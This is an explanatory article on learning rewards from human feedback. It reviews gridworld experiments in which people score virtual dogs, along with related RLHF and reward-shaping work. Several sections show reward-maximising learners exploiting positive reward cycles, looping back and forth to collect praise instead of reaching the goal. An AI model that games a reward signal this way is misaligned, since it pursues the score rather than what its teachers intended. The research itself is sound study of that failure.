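# How people reward and punish learning agents, and what this means for learning rewards from human feedback

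## What would make human feedback a fixed reward signal?

Evaluative feedback is a positive or negative signal that a person gives in response to an agent's behaviour, such as praise, a scolding or a score on a scale. People train children and animals with it, and since about 2000 researchers have let people train software agents and robots the same way. The methods come mostly from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The simplest way to apply these methods to human feedback is to use the feedback as the agent's reward. Whether this works depends on what people mean by their feedback.

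A simulated dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, with a house in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The dog's owner sits at a screen and wants it to learn to reach the house by the path. When the dog steps up, she moves a slider to "praise", which the program records as +0.5. She also praises its next two steps, up and then right. When it steps right again into the house, she gives it treats, worth +1. An algorithm adds up the scores, gets 2.5, and adjusts the dog's behaviour to earn the highest possible total on later walks. The scores in this example are invented, but *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used this layout and a similar slider, running from a mild shock at −1 through "doing nothing" at 0 to treats at +1.

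The owner meant something like "keep to the path and go inside", but the algorithm received four numbers as rewards. A dog that earns a high total reward may or may not do what she meant.

### What the algorithm computes

Reinforcement learning models such a task as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends only on the current situation and the agent's action.

| Element | Meaning | Example |
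|---|---|---|
| State $s$ | The situation the agent is in | The tile the dog stands on |
| Action $a$ | Something the agent can do there | One step up, down, left or right |
| Transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ | The probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ | A step up from the start leads to the tile above with probability 1 |
| Reward function $R(s,a,s')$ | A fixed rule that gives a number to each state, action and resulting state | +0.5 for stepping up from the start |
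| Policy $\pi(s,a)$ | The probability that the agent chooses each action in each state | An untrained dog at the start goes up half the time and right half the time |
| Discount factor $\gamma$ | A number from 0 to 1 that says how much a reward one step later counts against a reward now | With $\gamma = 0.9$, treats three steps away count as 0.729 |

The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted return, the sum of its rewards with later ones shrunk by the discount factor:

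$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the dog's walk is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + 0.729 = 2.084.

To choose a single step the agent needs to know what that step leads to. The action value $Q$ is the return it can expect after taking an action and then following a given policy; the state value $V$ is the average of the action values in a state, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, write them in terms of each other:

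$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

For a dog that always follows the path, $Q$ is easiest to calculate backward from the door. The last step has a $Q$ of 1, because the walk ends there. The step before it has 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, the one before that 1.76, and the first step 2.084. The owner gave the same praise for each of the first three steps, but their values differ because each includes the discounted rewards from later steps.

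The advantage says how much better an action is than the agent's average choice in that state under its current policy:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Every step along the path has an advantage of 0 for this dog, since it would take that step anyway. Suppose the dog strays from the last tile before the house into the garden (a scolding, −0.5), comes straight back (praise, +0.5) and then goes into the house. The detour has a $Q$ of 0.76, compared with 1 for the usual step, so its advantage is −0.24.

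A real learner starts without these values and has to estimate them. A standard method is Q-learning, which Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, give as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate, and the bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a new one, which adds the latest score to the best that seems available afterwards. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. After one walk, the estimate for entering the house is 0.5 and the estimate for each earlier step is 0.25. On the second walk, the estimate for the step just before the last rises to 0.6, and 0.225 of that comes from the treats one step later. Over repeated walks, scores come to affect the estimates for the earlier actions that led to them.

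### The fixed-reward assumption

According to MacGlashan and colleagues, human feedback can be used as a reward signal only if it is stationary and the teacher intends it as something to maximise. This condition is easier to examine in three parts.

1. The learner can sum the numbers over time without changing what the teacher meant.
2. A score depends only on the state, the action and the resulting state.
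3. The rule behind the scores stays the same during training.

A hand-written reward function meets the last two conditions by construction, and its designer accepts the first by choosing to write one. But a person giving feedback with a slider hasn't agreed to any of these conditions.

Summing feedback easily goes wrong. If the dog turns around on the last tile before the house and steps back, the owner does nothing, so that step scores 0. The dog then comes forward again to praise and goes in for its treats. This route is worth 0 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.26, compared with 1 for going straight in. A reward-maximising learner, one that seeks the largest sum of feedback, will therefore step back before going in, even though no single score was a mistake.

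*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation based on the difference between reward and value. Reward is a feature of an experience, and rewards need not be consistent with one another. Someone who cannot digest milk, for example, may enjoy ice cream and feel sick afterwards. Values do have to be consistent, because the value of opening a honey jar depends on the value of reaching into it. If the owner's praise means "that step leads somewhere good", it already describes the step's value, and an algorithm that adds later scores to it counts the same future outcomes twice. In experiments, people mostly judge the action itself, praising a correct step for being correct, whereas a sound system of incentives would need much more care over the intermediate steps.

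The problem arises only when a task involves a sequence of choices and the learner looks ahead. With $\gamma = 0$, the return is a single score, and Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* that a learner that maximises reward then behaves like one that takes praise to mean "correct". The same holds for a task with only one choice, such as pressing a lever once. Good results on single-choice tasks are therefore weak evidence about longer ones.

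A reward function can depend on anything the designer includes in the state. If a dog's owner is stricter when it rains, the designer can add the weather to the state, and a reward function can still represent the owner's feedback. This is harder when feedback depends on something outside any description of the environment, and the main example is the learner's own competence. In an experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, people tended to reward a dog's middling step if the dog had behaved badly before, and to punish the same step if the dog had already done as well or better. The tile, action and resulting tile were identical in both cases, so a reward function would have to give both the same score.

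A score may not refer to the action the algorithm assigns it to. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning, and her teachers sent scores from −1 to +1 with a mouse. They could also click on an object to show that a score was about that object. The instructions described these object-specific scores as feedback, but 15 of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, where the reward made sense only as a hint about what to pick up next. For eight people, fewer than half of the object-specific rewards concerned the object Sophie had last used. The Q-learner treated all these hints as rewards for the action she had just taken. Rewards made up 69.8% of all scores on average, and people already favoured reward in the first quarter of training,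 before Sophie performed well.

The last condition is that feedback stays constant over time. Q-learning keeps revising its estimates towards recent scores, so if the owner stops praising a step the dog has mastered, the estimate for that step falls even though she is satisfied with it. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho and colleagues found that people did reward correct steps less as a dog improved, though the rewards stayed positive. Human learners would be expected to respond differently to such a change. *Social is special* gives the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student goes on writing that way after the mentor eventually stops reading his work, which a pure reward-maximiser would have no reason to do.

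Constancy and context are hard to separate. If scores depend on how well the dog currently behaves, they will change as it learns, even if the owner's rule stays the same. But a bored or tired owner also gives less, so a decline alone does not show that she is responding to the dog's skill.

### Reward, data or evidence

A designer can put a person's scores to work in at least three ways, and they lean on the fixed-reward assumption to different degrees.

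The most direct approach is to use each score as reward. An early example is Cobot, a program that lived in the text-based online community LambdaMOO. Other users could reward or punish it at any time, and its learning algorithm assigned each signal to the current state and action and passed it back to earlier ones. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, in *Cobot* (2001), logged 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users between May and October 2000. For users who showed clear preferences, Cobot learned matching behaviour. Yet its average reward fell over those months, partly because users grew bored with what they had once liked and partly because satisfied users stopped scoring it. Isbell and colleagues concluded that they did not have a "fixed, consistent reward function" to learn from, and that average reward, which the method aims to increase, was a poor measure of success there.

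Another approach is to fit a reward model, a function that predicts a reward for new behaviour, to human judgements and then train a policy on its predictions. This is the common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and the judgements may be scores or comparisons between two behaviours. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), researchers can fit the model with ordinary supervised learning and evaluate it separately, and the agent can keep practising on episodes that nobody has scored. These gains make better use of the person's time, but they do not by themselves make it safe to sum the rewards. A model that accurately predicts +0.5 for every step forward along the path, and 0 for the step back, gives the dog the same incentive to turn around at the door. An early system called TAMER, which fits a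 model to a trainer's scores, avoids this by choosing the action with the highest predicted score without considering later scores.

The remaining option is to treat a score as evidence about the target policy, the behaviour the teacher wants the agent to learn. In the 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues call this action-signalling: praise marks an action as correct, punishment marks it as incorrect, and neither is a quantity to collect. Their learner starts with a prior belief about each possible target policy $\pi^*$ and updates it by Bayes' rule after a history $h_t$ of states, actions and scores $f_i$:

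$$P(\pi^*\mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*)$$

Suppose the dog starts out thinking that up and right are equally likely to be the correct step from the start tile, and expects praise nine times in ten for a correct step and one time in ten for a wrong one. One round of praise for going up raises the probability of "up" from 0.5 to 0.9, and another raises it to about 0.99. Further praise adds almost nothing, so the dog has no reason to go back and earn more. This approach requires a model of how teachers give feedback, the term $P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*)$, and that model can be wrong too. Feedback can also be evidence of relative rather than absolute quality. COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built, takes each score as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the learner's current behavior. The same step can therefore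 earn praise when that behavior is poor and a scolding when it is good.

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in tests with synthetic feedback, whether such algorithms converge depends critically on whether the feedback matches the interpretation built into them. How people actually use a slider therefore matters for designing these algorithms, as well as for psychology.

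### Where the evidence comes from

*Social is special* recounts how, in the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists took the principles of operant conditioning, in which rewards and punishments make a behaviour more or less frequent, from animal laboratories and applied them to raising children. The programme had some successes but lost supporters, and the field turned to learning by observation and instruction. Computer scientists were later similarly disappointed when they let people train reward-maximising agents such as Cobot. Psychologists and computer scientists co-authored the work on virtual dogs.

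Most of the core experiments are small. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do short online tasks for pay, scored cartoon dogs on grids with a handful of tiles. In several studies the dog did not learn, and the experimenters had scripted every step. Scripting helps with this question because everyone judges the same movement, so any difference in the scores has to come from the teacher. But the experiments also leave out a lot. In their 2015 paper, Ho and colleagues describe their own tasks as simple gridworlds, and their models don't account for the possibility that a dog might generalise from one path tile to the next.

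People have mostly built larger systems without settling this question. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that most models of human feedback in reinforcement learning are static and treat people as noisy but unbiased, and that these models should be personal, contextual and dynamic. Their position paper lists research questions but reports no new data. The nine-tile garden is still one of the better sources of measurements of how people score an agent's individual steps.

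## Do people judge what the agent did or where it ended up?

Ho and colleagues call training a dog in the nine-tile garden the Path-Following task. The correct walk is up, up, right, right. Each step leads to exactly one tile, so we can't tell from a single score whether a person was judging the step or the tile. We can tell by comparing the scores for two different steps onto the same tile. For example, a dog can reach the top left corner from below, on its way to the house, or from the right, after turning back. Someone who judges the step will praise only the dog on its way to the house, while someone who judges the tile will praise both.

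### One step from each of 24 dogs

Experiment 1a in the 2019 paper collected a score for every possible step. Forty people took part through Mechanical Turk for $1 each, and the experimenters excluded one because of a technical error. Participants read that they would help train a school of 24 dogs to reach the house while keeping to the path and avoiding the garden. There were 24 possible steps (two from each corner tile, three from each edge tile and four from the centre), and a dog of a different colour took each one. After each dog turned and walked onto the next tile, the participant scored the step with a slider. The steps came in random order, except that no dog started where the last one had stopped, so that people wouldn't take the steps for one continuous walk.

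Under the instructions, equal distances from the middle of the slider meant equally good or bad feedback. People placed 79% of their scores within 0.05 of one of the slider's five labels, but only 10.5% that close to "doing nothing", the label at zero. A comparison of three simplified teachers shows that someone designing incentives for this task would have used zero more often.

| Step | Sets incentives | Marks correct actions | Marks permitted tiles |
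|---|---|---|---|
| Forward along the path | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Back along the path | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Into or across the garden | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| From the garden onto the path | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Into the house | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| *Total for a loop through the garden* | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| *Total for one step forward and one back* | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The loop through the garden runs up, up, right, down, down, left, and ends on the starting tile. It contains three correct steps, two bad ones and a return to the path. Over the whole loop, the agent loses points under the incentive teacher's scores and gains points under the other two teachers' scores.

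### Scores that would pay a dog to go in circles

A loop with a net gain is a positive reward cycle. If $F$ is the teacher's feedback on a step, the condition is

$$F(s_0,a_0,s_1)+\gamma F(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\dots+\gamma^n F(s_n,a_n,s_0) > 0$$

A reward-maximising dog would rather keep walking a loop with a positive total score than go home. A teacher who meant her scores as incentives would therefore have to avoid creating such loops, while a teacher who used scores to mark steps as correct would have no reason to avoid them. People's scores do create these loops, which is evidence against the view that they mean their scores as incentives.

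Adding up slider positions assumes that a shock at −1 exactly cancels treats at +1, and participants might not see it that way. Ho and colleagues therefore asked them, after the task, whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of feedback to nothing. For one shock followed by one biscuit, 16 people thought the dog would accept and 16 thought it would not. But 35 of the 39 thought a dog would accept two scoldings followed by four praises, the feedback that a simple action-marking teacher gives along the garden loop.

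The analysis then checked five loops: three back-and-forth moves on the path and two longer circuits through the garden. A path loop counted as a positive reward cycle if the person had scored both steps above zero. A garden loop counted only if the person's own answers about dogs implied that the sequence was worth having. Of the 39 people, 36 produced at least one positive reward cycle. This count doesn't depend on any assumption about discounting or what the numbers on the slider mean.

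"At least one of five" is a lenient test, though, because someone who scored every step up or down by tossing a coin would reward both halves of at least one path loop about 58% of the time. The garden loop is better evidence, since the team had predicted it in advance and a coin-tosser's total would average zero. The participants' total averaged +1.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.61. The team also worked out how a reward-maximising dog with $\gamma = 0.99$ would behave under each person's scores. For 38 of the 39 people, the dog returned to a tile it had already visited.

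No dog in this experiment took more than one step, so teachers never saw one exploit a loop. A teacher who meant the scores as incentives but planned only one step at a time might have given the same scores, then corrected them after seeing the result. The design therefore rules out incentives that were carefully balanced from the start, but not flawed ones that teachers would later correct. In Experiment 3 the dogs did learn, so people could make such corrections, but the loops persisted.

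Ho and colleagues also concede that the two uses of feedback can overlap. Praise and shocks seem to mean what they do because one is pleasant and the other unpleasant. If they were arbitrary signs, a teacher could just as well use a shock to mean "correct", and it is hard to imagine anyone doing so.

### The people who scored the tile

The loop through the garden doesn't show whether people judge the step the agent took or the tile it reached, because the loop earns the agent net positive reward from both kinds of teacher. To find out, the team grouped participants by how similar their scores were, leaving out the two steps that start from the house. This produced two large groups and several small ones.

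- Fifteen people signalled correct actions. On average they rewarded steps that fitted the target behaviour and punished steps that did not.
- Sixteen people rewarded any step onto a permitted tile, even one that led away from the house. Ho and colleagues call this state training.
- The remaining eight fitted neither pattern well.

The researchers had not predicted state training from either of their hypotheses. It was also as common as the pattern they had predicted, so "people judge actions" is too simple a summary of the experiment. Later reviews tend to keep that summary. Najar and Chetouani, citing this line of work, write that evaluative feedback directly informs the learner about the optimality of the action it performed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise presents human feedback as information about the policy. Both descriptions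 fit the fifteen people who judged actions, but praise from the sixteen who used state training meant something closer to permission for the agent to be where it was.

The difference matters even to a learner that doesn't try to collect praise. On the tile halfway up the left side, a dog can go up (correct), down (back to the start) or right (into the garden). Suppose the dog starts with all three equally likely to be the target action, and expects praise nine times in ten for a correct step and one time in ten for a wrong one. An action-signalling teacher praises "up" and scolds the other two, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of "up" to about 0.98. A state trainer praises both "up" and "down" and scolds only "right". "Up" and "down" then each have a probability of about 0.497, so the dog learns to stay out of the garden but not which way the house is.

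So state training does communicate something, but this particular learner would misread it. Praising both directions is contradictory if praise means "correct", but not if it means "permitted". The authors think state training fits their action-signalling account in this task but may not in other settings. The worked example suggests that even here, it fits only on a generous reading of what the signal is about.

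They offer two explanations for state training. State trainers may have been teaching in stages, starting with "stay on the path" and leaving the way to the house for later. Experiment 1a can't test this, because each dog left after a single step, before a second lesson was possible. Or state trainers may have assumed that a dog sees two types of tile, path and garden, and applies what it learns on one path tile to the rest. Such a dog needs only a few scores to learn where it may walk, and treats at the door can then teach it where to go. Giving every tile a different appearance would test this second explanation, because there would be no types to generalise over. If state training then disappeared, the explanation would be more plausible.

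Confusion about the task explains at most part of the state trainers' behavior. Before they started, participants described in their own words what the dog was supposed to learn, and only five of the sixteen state trainers did not mention going to the house. The wording of the instructions may also have contributed. The instructions named one goal and two rules about places, and a state trainer scores each dog on whether it obeyed the rules. A task described only as "teach the dog to get home" might produce fewer state trainers.

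The number of state trainers also depends on the method. In their 2015 conference paper, Ho and colleagues reported groups of 17, 17 and 5 for the same 39 people. To measure the distance between two people's scores, the 2015 analysis squared the gaps before adding them up, which gives more weight to a few large disagreements, whereas the 2019 analysis added the gaps without squaring them. This change moved at least three people from a large group to the mixed remainder. The two patterns remained roughly balanced, but the exact counts are not very reliable. The 2015 paper also reports that only one participant scored the dogs in the way that would suit a reward-maximiser.

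The two papers use the same data, so they are not independent replications. The figure "36 of 39" appears in both but means different things. In 2015 it was the number of people whose scores along the garden loop added up to more than zero, and in 2019 it was the number with at least one of the five loops.

### Shocks and biscuits, or scolding and praise

The slider in Experiment 1a mixed standard reinforcers (shocks and treats) with verbal feedback such as "good dog." If participants thought of the ends of the scale as incentives and the middle as communication, adding up the scores would make little sense.

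Experiment 1b tested this with 80 new participants, 40 per scale. One scale was entirely physical, running from a shock through a tap and a rub to a biscuit. The other was verbal, running from harsh scolding to strong praise. The questions about dogs' preferences changed to match the new labels, and everything else stayed the same.

| People who produced | Physical scale (of 40) | Verbal scale (of 40) |
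|---|---|---|
| Any positive reward cycle | 36 | 35 |
| A cycle on the path only | 28 | 27 |
| A cycle through path and garden | 27 | 22 |

Neither these differences nor the difference in the scores themselves was statistically detectable. With 40 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and the difference between 27 and 22 is consistent with one. Still, people gave biscuits much as they gave compliments, so the loops in Experiment 1a were not a side effect of mixed labels. Unlike the 2015 paper, Experiment 1b is also an independent repetition, though it comes from the same laboratory and uses the same garden.

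The middle row helps show whether people judge actions or tiles. To create a cycle on the path, a person has to give positive scores both for a step forward and for the step straight back. Someone who punished every wrong step could never do this, yet 55 of the 80 people did. One mild reward for one backward step is enough to count, so the 55 aren't necessarily all state trainers. But the result suggests that giving some credit for being on the path is more common than the group of 16 out of 39 implies, and that many people mix the two ways of judging.

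### Praise for something the robot has not done yet

When a dog vanishes after one step, its teacher has no reason to comment on the next one. When the learner keeps acting, people start to use feedback to guide what it does next, as Thomaz and colleagues found in 2006 with Sophie, the simulated kitchen robot.

Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, with flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. She can turn, pick things up, put them down and use one thing on another. To bake the cake, she has to combine the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them, move the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with a reward of −1. Sophie keeps acting while her teacher adjusts the score, and if several scores arrive during one action, only the latest counts.

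The participants could not give Sophie instructions or do anything for her. They earned between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake she could bake alone afterwards. All but one succeeded in teaching her.

The clearest sign of guidance is that most teachers praised a bowl or tray while it was still empty on the shelf. In interviews, many said they used object-specific scores to point to the next object. Others said they never understood what those scores meant to Sophie. Many tried them early on but stopped using them because the scores "did not seem to be working". They were right, because the algorithm ignored which object the teacher had clicked.

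This is good evidence that people want to guide a learner, but weaker evidence of how often they do it through ordinary scores. The experimenters let participants point at objects, and pointing at an object encourages people to think about what to do with it. When a participant sent a general score, the log didn't show whether it was a comment on the last action or encouragement for the next. Participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, which the team considered above average, so the habit wasn't confined to people new to such systems. For the next version of the game, the team planned to let people give guidance with the right mouse button and feedback with the left.

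### What people say when they have more than a slider

A slider forces every kind of comment into one number. Researchers can learn more about what people are judging if they let them explain.

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played ten games each, with one person teaching the other through written messages. An automatic classifier found evaluations in 63% of episodes, descriptions in 34% and direct commands in 6%. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and switch to evaluations as the learner's score improved. According to the paper, commands were rare because it is harder to spell out a whole route in words than to describe which features of the task are desirable. State training resembles such a description, but it uses 24 separate scores to convey that path tiles are fine and garden tiles are not. If the sixteen were doing this, they would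 probably have written it in a single sentence had the experiment allowed it.

*Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) asked people to write how they would help a robot learn, instead of asking for scores. Its 34 participants watched six videos of two robots learning by trial and error, one cleaning a room laid out as an eight-by-eight grid and the other pushing a box of medication across a table. They wrote one answer after each video, for a total of 204.

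Hilpert and colleagues sorted the aims behind these answers into categories, two of which correspond closely to action and outcome. Behavioural aims concern how the robot carries out the task. For example, one participant wanted the arm "to slow down a bit". Goal aims concern what the robot achieves, such as reaching the dirt or leaving the furniture intact. Another category covers the information the robot has, such as where the objects are. Hilpert and colleagues also describe evaluative feedback as applying to past or assumed future behaviour, which fits what Sophie's teachers did with the bowl.

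The study is exploratory. A single investigator did most of the coding, though colleagues and a workshop of 26 people reviewed the result. Participants also described help that they never had to give. The categories show what teachers may care about, but not which of these concerns affects a particular score. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) draws a similar distinction between feedback on an action, on a mistaken guess about the goal, on a general preference and on the limits of acceptable help. It warns developers not to treat these as interchangeable, but presents the distinction as a research challenge, not a measured result.

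In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested which kinds of dog people could teach. They recruited 791 people and analysed data from 749 of them. The dog moved along a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end, and it had to learn to head for the door from every tile. It always started next to the door, so the teacher first had to get it to move away and then teach it to come back. The best possible teacher needs 11 steps on average.

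People successfully trained about half of the dogs that ignored future rewards ($\gamma = 0$) within the limit of 40 steps, the best result of any type. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the success rate fell below a quarter. This is consistent with people intending each score to be taken by itself. But two kinds of action-signalling dog, which also ignore the future, succeeded only 26% to 33% of the time. One of them differed from the best learner only in averaging all past scores for a step, whereas the best learner gave 90% of the weight to the newest. The teacher has to reverse earlier lessons in this task, so a dog that gives old scores a lot of weight is at a disadvantage even if it interprets praise as the teacher intends.

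Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect a student they can predict and steer from moment to moment. They support this with a proof that an ideal teacher could train every Q-learner equally fast, so any difference in success would come from the human teachers. However, the teacher in the proof can give rewards of any size, while the participants' slider only went from −1 to +1. Some of the dogs may have been harder to train with that slider, even for an ideal teacher.

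In the same experiment, unlike in the nine-tile garden, the dog's move could differ from its choice. About one step in ten was random, and on those steps a squirrel appeared and the dog ran towards it. Participants knew that it would do so whatever it had learned, and a display above the garden showed which way it had meant to go. A teacher who judges the dog's choice should discount a step towards a squirrel, while one who judges where the dog ended up should score it like any other. The published analysis covers how often training succeeded and how long it took, so comparing scores for steps with and without a squirrel would be a new test of which of the two people judge.

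## What goes wrong when an agent maximises feedback on its actions?

A dog that maximises its total score can keep walking back and forth even if its teacher scolds it for turning back. Suppose it stands on the last path tile before the house. Going in earns treats (+1) and ends the walk. Stepping back earns a mild scolding (−0.25), and stepping forward again earns praise (+0.5). The teacher has marked each step correctly, but each round trip earns the dog a net 0.25 before discounting.

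Whether the dog goes in depends on its discount factor. One round trip takes two steps and is worth −0.25 + 0.5γ, and each later trip is worth γ² times the one before it. Going back and forth forever is therefore worth

$$(-0.25+0.5\gamma)(1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots)=\frac{-0.25+0.5\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

| Discount factor γ | Value of looping forever | Value of going in | What the dog does |
|---|---|---|---|
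| 0 | −0.25 | 1 | Goes in |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 1 | Goes in |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1 | Loops |
| 0.99 | 12.3 | 1 | Loops |

The switch comes at a γ of about 0.896. Below that, the loop can still yield a net gain (0.15 per round at γ = 0.8), but the dog goes into the house because it would rather have the treats now. In an appendix to their 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues use a stricter definition of a positive reward cycle, which counts a loop only if the learner gets a larger return from it than from the target behaviour. They prove that fixed feedback containing such a loop can't teach the target behaviour to a learner that ends up with the reward-maximising policy, because the target behaviour doesn't maximise reward.

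Bigger treats don't work well for a patient dog. At γ = 0.99 they would have to be worth more than 12.3, and the slider stops at 1. The teacher could instead cut the praise for stepping forward to 0.25 or change the scolding for stepping back to −0.5. Either change makes the round trip a loss at any γ below 1. A time limit doesn't solve the problem. A dog that knows it has ten steps and doesn't discount will walk to the last tile, make three round trips and go in on the tenth step, which earns it 3.25 instead of the 2.5 it would get for going straight in.

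### Rewards that no loop can exploit

Engineers ran into these loops with reward functions they had written themselves. An agent that earns reward only at the goal may take a long time to find it, so designers often add shaping rewards for progress along the way. One simulated cyclist, rewarded for moving towards its goal, learned to ride in circles and collect that reward forever. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack a form they call potential-based.

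The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and rewards the agent for changes in it. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* give the shaping reward as

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Take γ = 1 and let the potential be −0.5 for each step that remains to the house. The tiles along the path then have potentials of −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5, and the house has 0. Each step forward earns +0.5 and each step back costs 0.5, so a round trip earns nothing. The same cancellation happens on any route, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

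$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)]=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the route ends where it began and γ = 1, the sum is zero. With γ below 1, a loop can have a small nonzero total, but the rest of the walk cancels it. Every complete walk to the house earns $-\Phi(s_0)$ in shaping rewards, and so, in the limit, does a walk that never ends. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change their ranking, which still depends on the treats at the house.

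Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner given potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one given no shaping but with the potentials added to its initial Q estimates. The potentials act as a first guess about value, which experience can correct.

Praise for correct steps looks similar. On the path alone it can have the right form, as in the example above with +0.5 forward and −0.5 back, but it loses that form once the dog can also walk through the garden. Starting halfway up the left side, a dog can go up, right, down into the garden and left onto the tile where it began. A teacher who marks correct actions praises three of these steps, including the one out of the garden, and scolds the step into it. The dog is back at its old potential but has gained one point. To cancel that gain, the penalty for stepping into the garden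 would have to be 1.5, which is more than the slider's worst shock.

Feedback on whether actions are correct generally doesn't match changes in a potential. A potential depends only on where the dog is, so its gains and losses cancel when the dog returns to where it started. Praise for correct actions need not cancel, because every tile has a correct action, even tiles the dog should never have entered. The dog can therefore make one mistake and then collect praise for several steps of recovery.

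According to Ng and colleagues, the potential-based form is also necessary, because any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other patterns of feedback may still work in some tasks, but a teacher who uses them has no general guarantee and has to check whether the agent can gain reward by repeating a loop in that task.

### Teachers who watch the loop happen

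Human teachers might not need a guarantee if they notice a dog going in circles and change their scores. Ho and colleagues let teachers do this in Experiments 3a, 3b and 3c. Each experiment had 180 participants, who each trained one learner in the nine-tile garden over ten "game days". A day ended when the learner reached the house or had taken ten steps. Participants gave feedback with five buttons, from a shock to a biscuit, instead of the slider. They expected a bonus that depended on how well the learner later did alone.

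Each participant got one of six algorithms. Four maximised reward.

- Two were model-free: they used a form of Q-learning and had to discover the value of each step by trial and error. One started with all estimates at zero, while the other started optimistically, at +3.5, which encourages a learner to try things it hasn't done yet.
- Two were model-based: they knew where each step led and recalculated the best plan after every score. Again, one started neutral and the other optimistic.

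The remaining two treated feedback as action-signalling. One began with all 2,592 possible target policies equally likely. The other considered only policies that would be best if each tile were worth −1, 0 or +1.

The experiments varied the learner's behaviour and appearance. In Experiment 3a, the dog explored by departing from its learned policy on one step in five. In 3b it always followed that policy, so teachers saw exactly what it had learned. In 3c the learner explored again but was now Alex, a four-year-old with muddy shoes who had to reach the bathroom along the wooden floor without stepping on the white carpet. Teachers gave Alex feedback with buttons that ranged from harsh scolding to high praise.

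People taught all six types of learner to stay on the path. In 3a and 3c, the types did not differ detectably in how much time they spent there. In 3b, the action-signalling dogs almost never left the path, and the odds were about 27 to 1 that a reward-maximising dog was on it.

Ho and colleagues counted a day as a success if the learner reached the house in fewer than seven steps, which in this garden means four or six steps.

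| Experiment | Learner | Advantage of action-signalling learners | Growth of that advantage per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | Dog that explores | 0.35 (SE 0.09) | 0.07 (SE 0.02) |
| 3b | Dog that does not explore | 1.71 (SE 0.39) | 1.03 (SE 0.19) |
| 3c | Child that explores | 0.40 (SE 0.09) | 0.11 (SE 0.02) |

These are coefficients on the log-odds of success. Their size depends on how the analysis coded the six groups, so their signs and standard errors are more informative than their size. All six are clearly above zero. The paper also makes a stronger claim than a difference in success rates: participants in 3a were unable to teach the complete task to any of the reward-maximising learners, though some of those learners did better than others.

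Model-based learners are better at finding the most rewarding plan, but they had lower success rates than model-free ones in all three experiments. Optimistic learners also did worse in 3a and 3b than neutral ones, which tend to settle for the first good thing they find, though in 3c the optimistic learners did better. If people's scores had been sound incentives, better maximisers should have been easier to train. Instead, the learners that got home more often were mostly those that had failed to find the loops.

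Teachers also didn't reduce the rewards that kept the loops going. In 3a, they gave reward-maximising and action-signalling dogs almost the same scores for the three correct steps before the house (coefficient 0.002, standard error 0.010), and gave model-based dogs slightly higher scores than model-free ones. In 3b, reward-maximising dogs got higher scores for correct steps close to the house, and in 3c there was no detectable difference.

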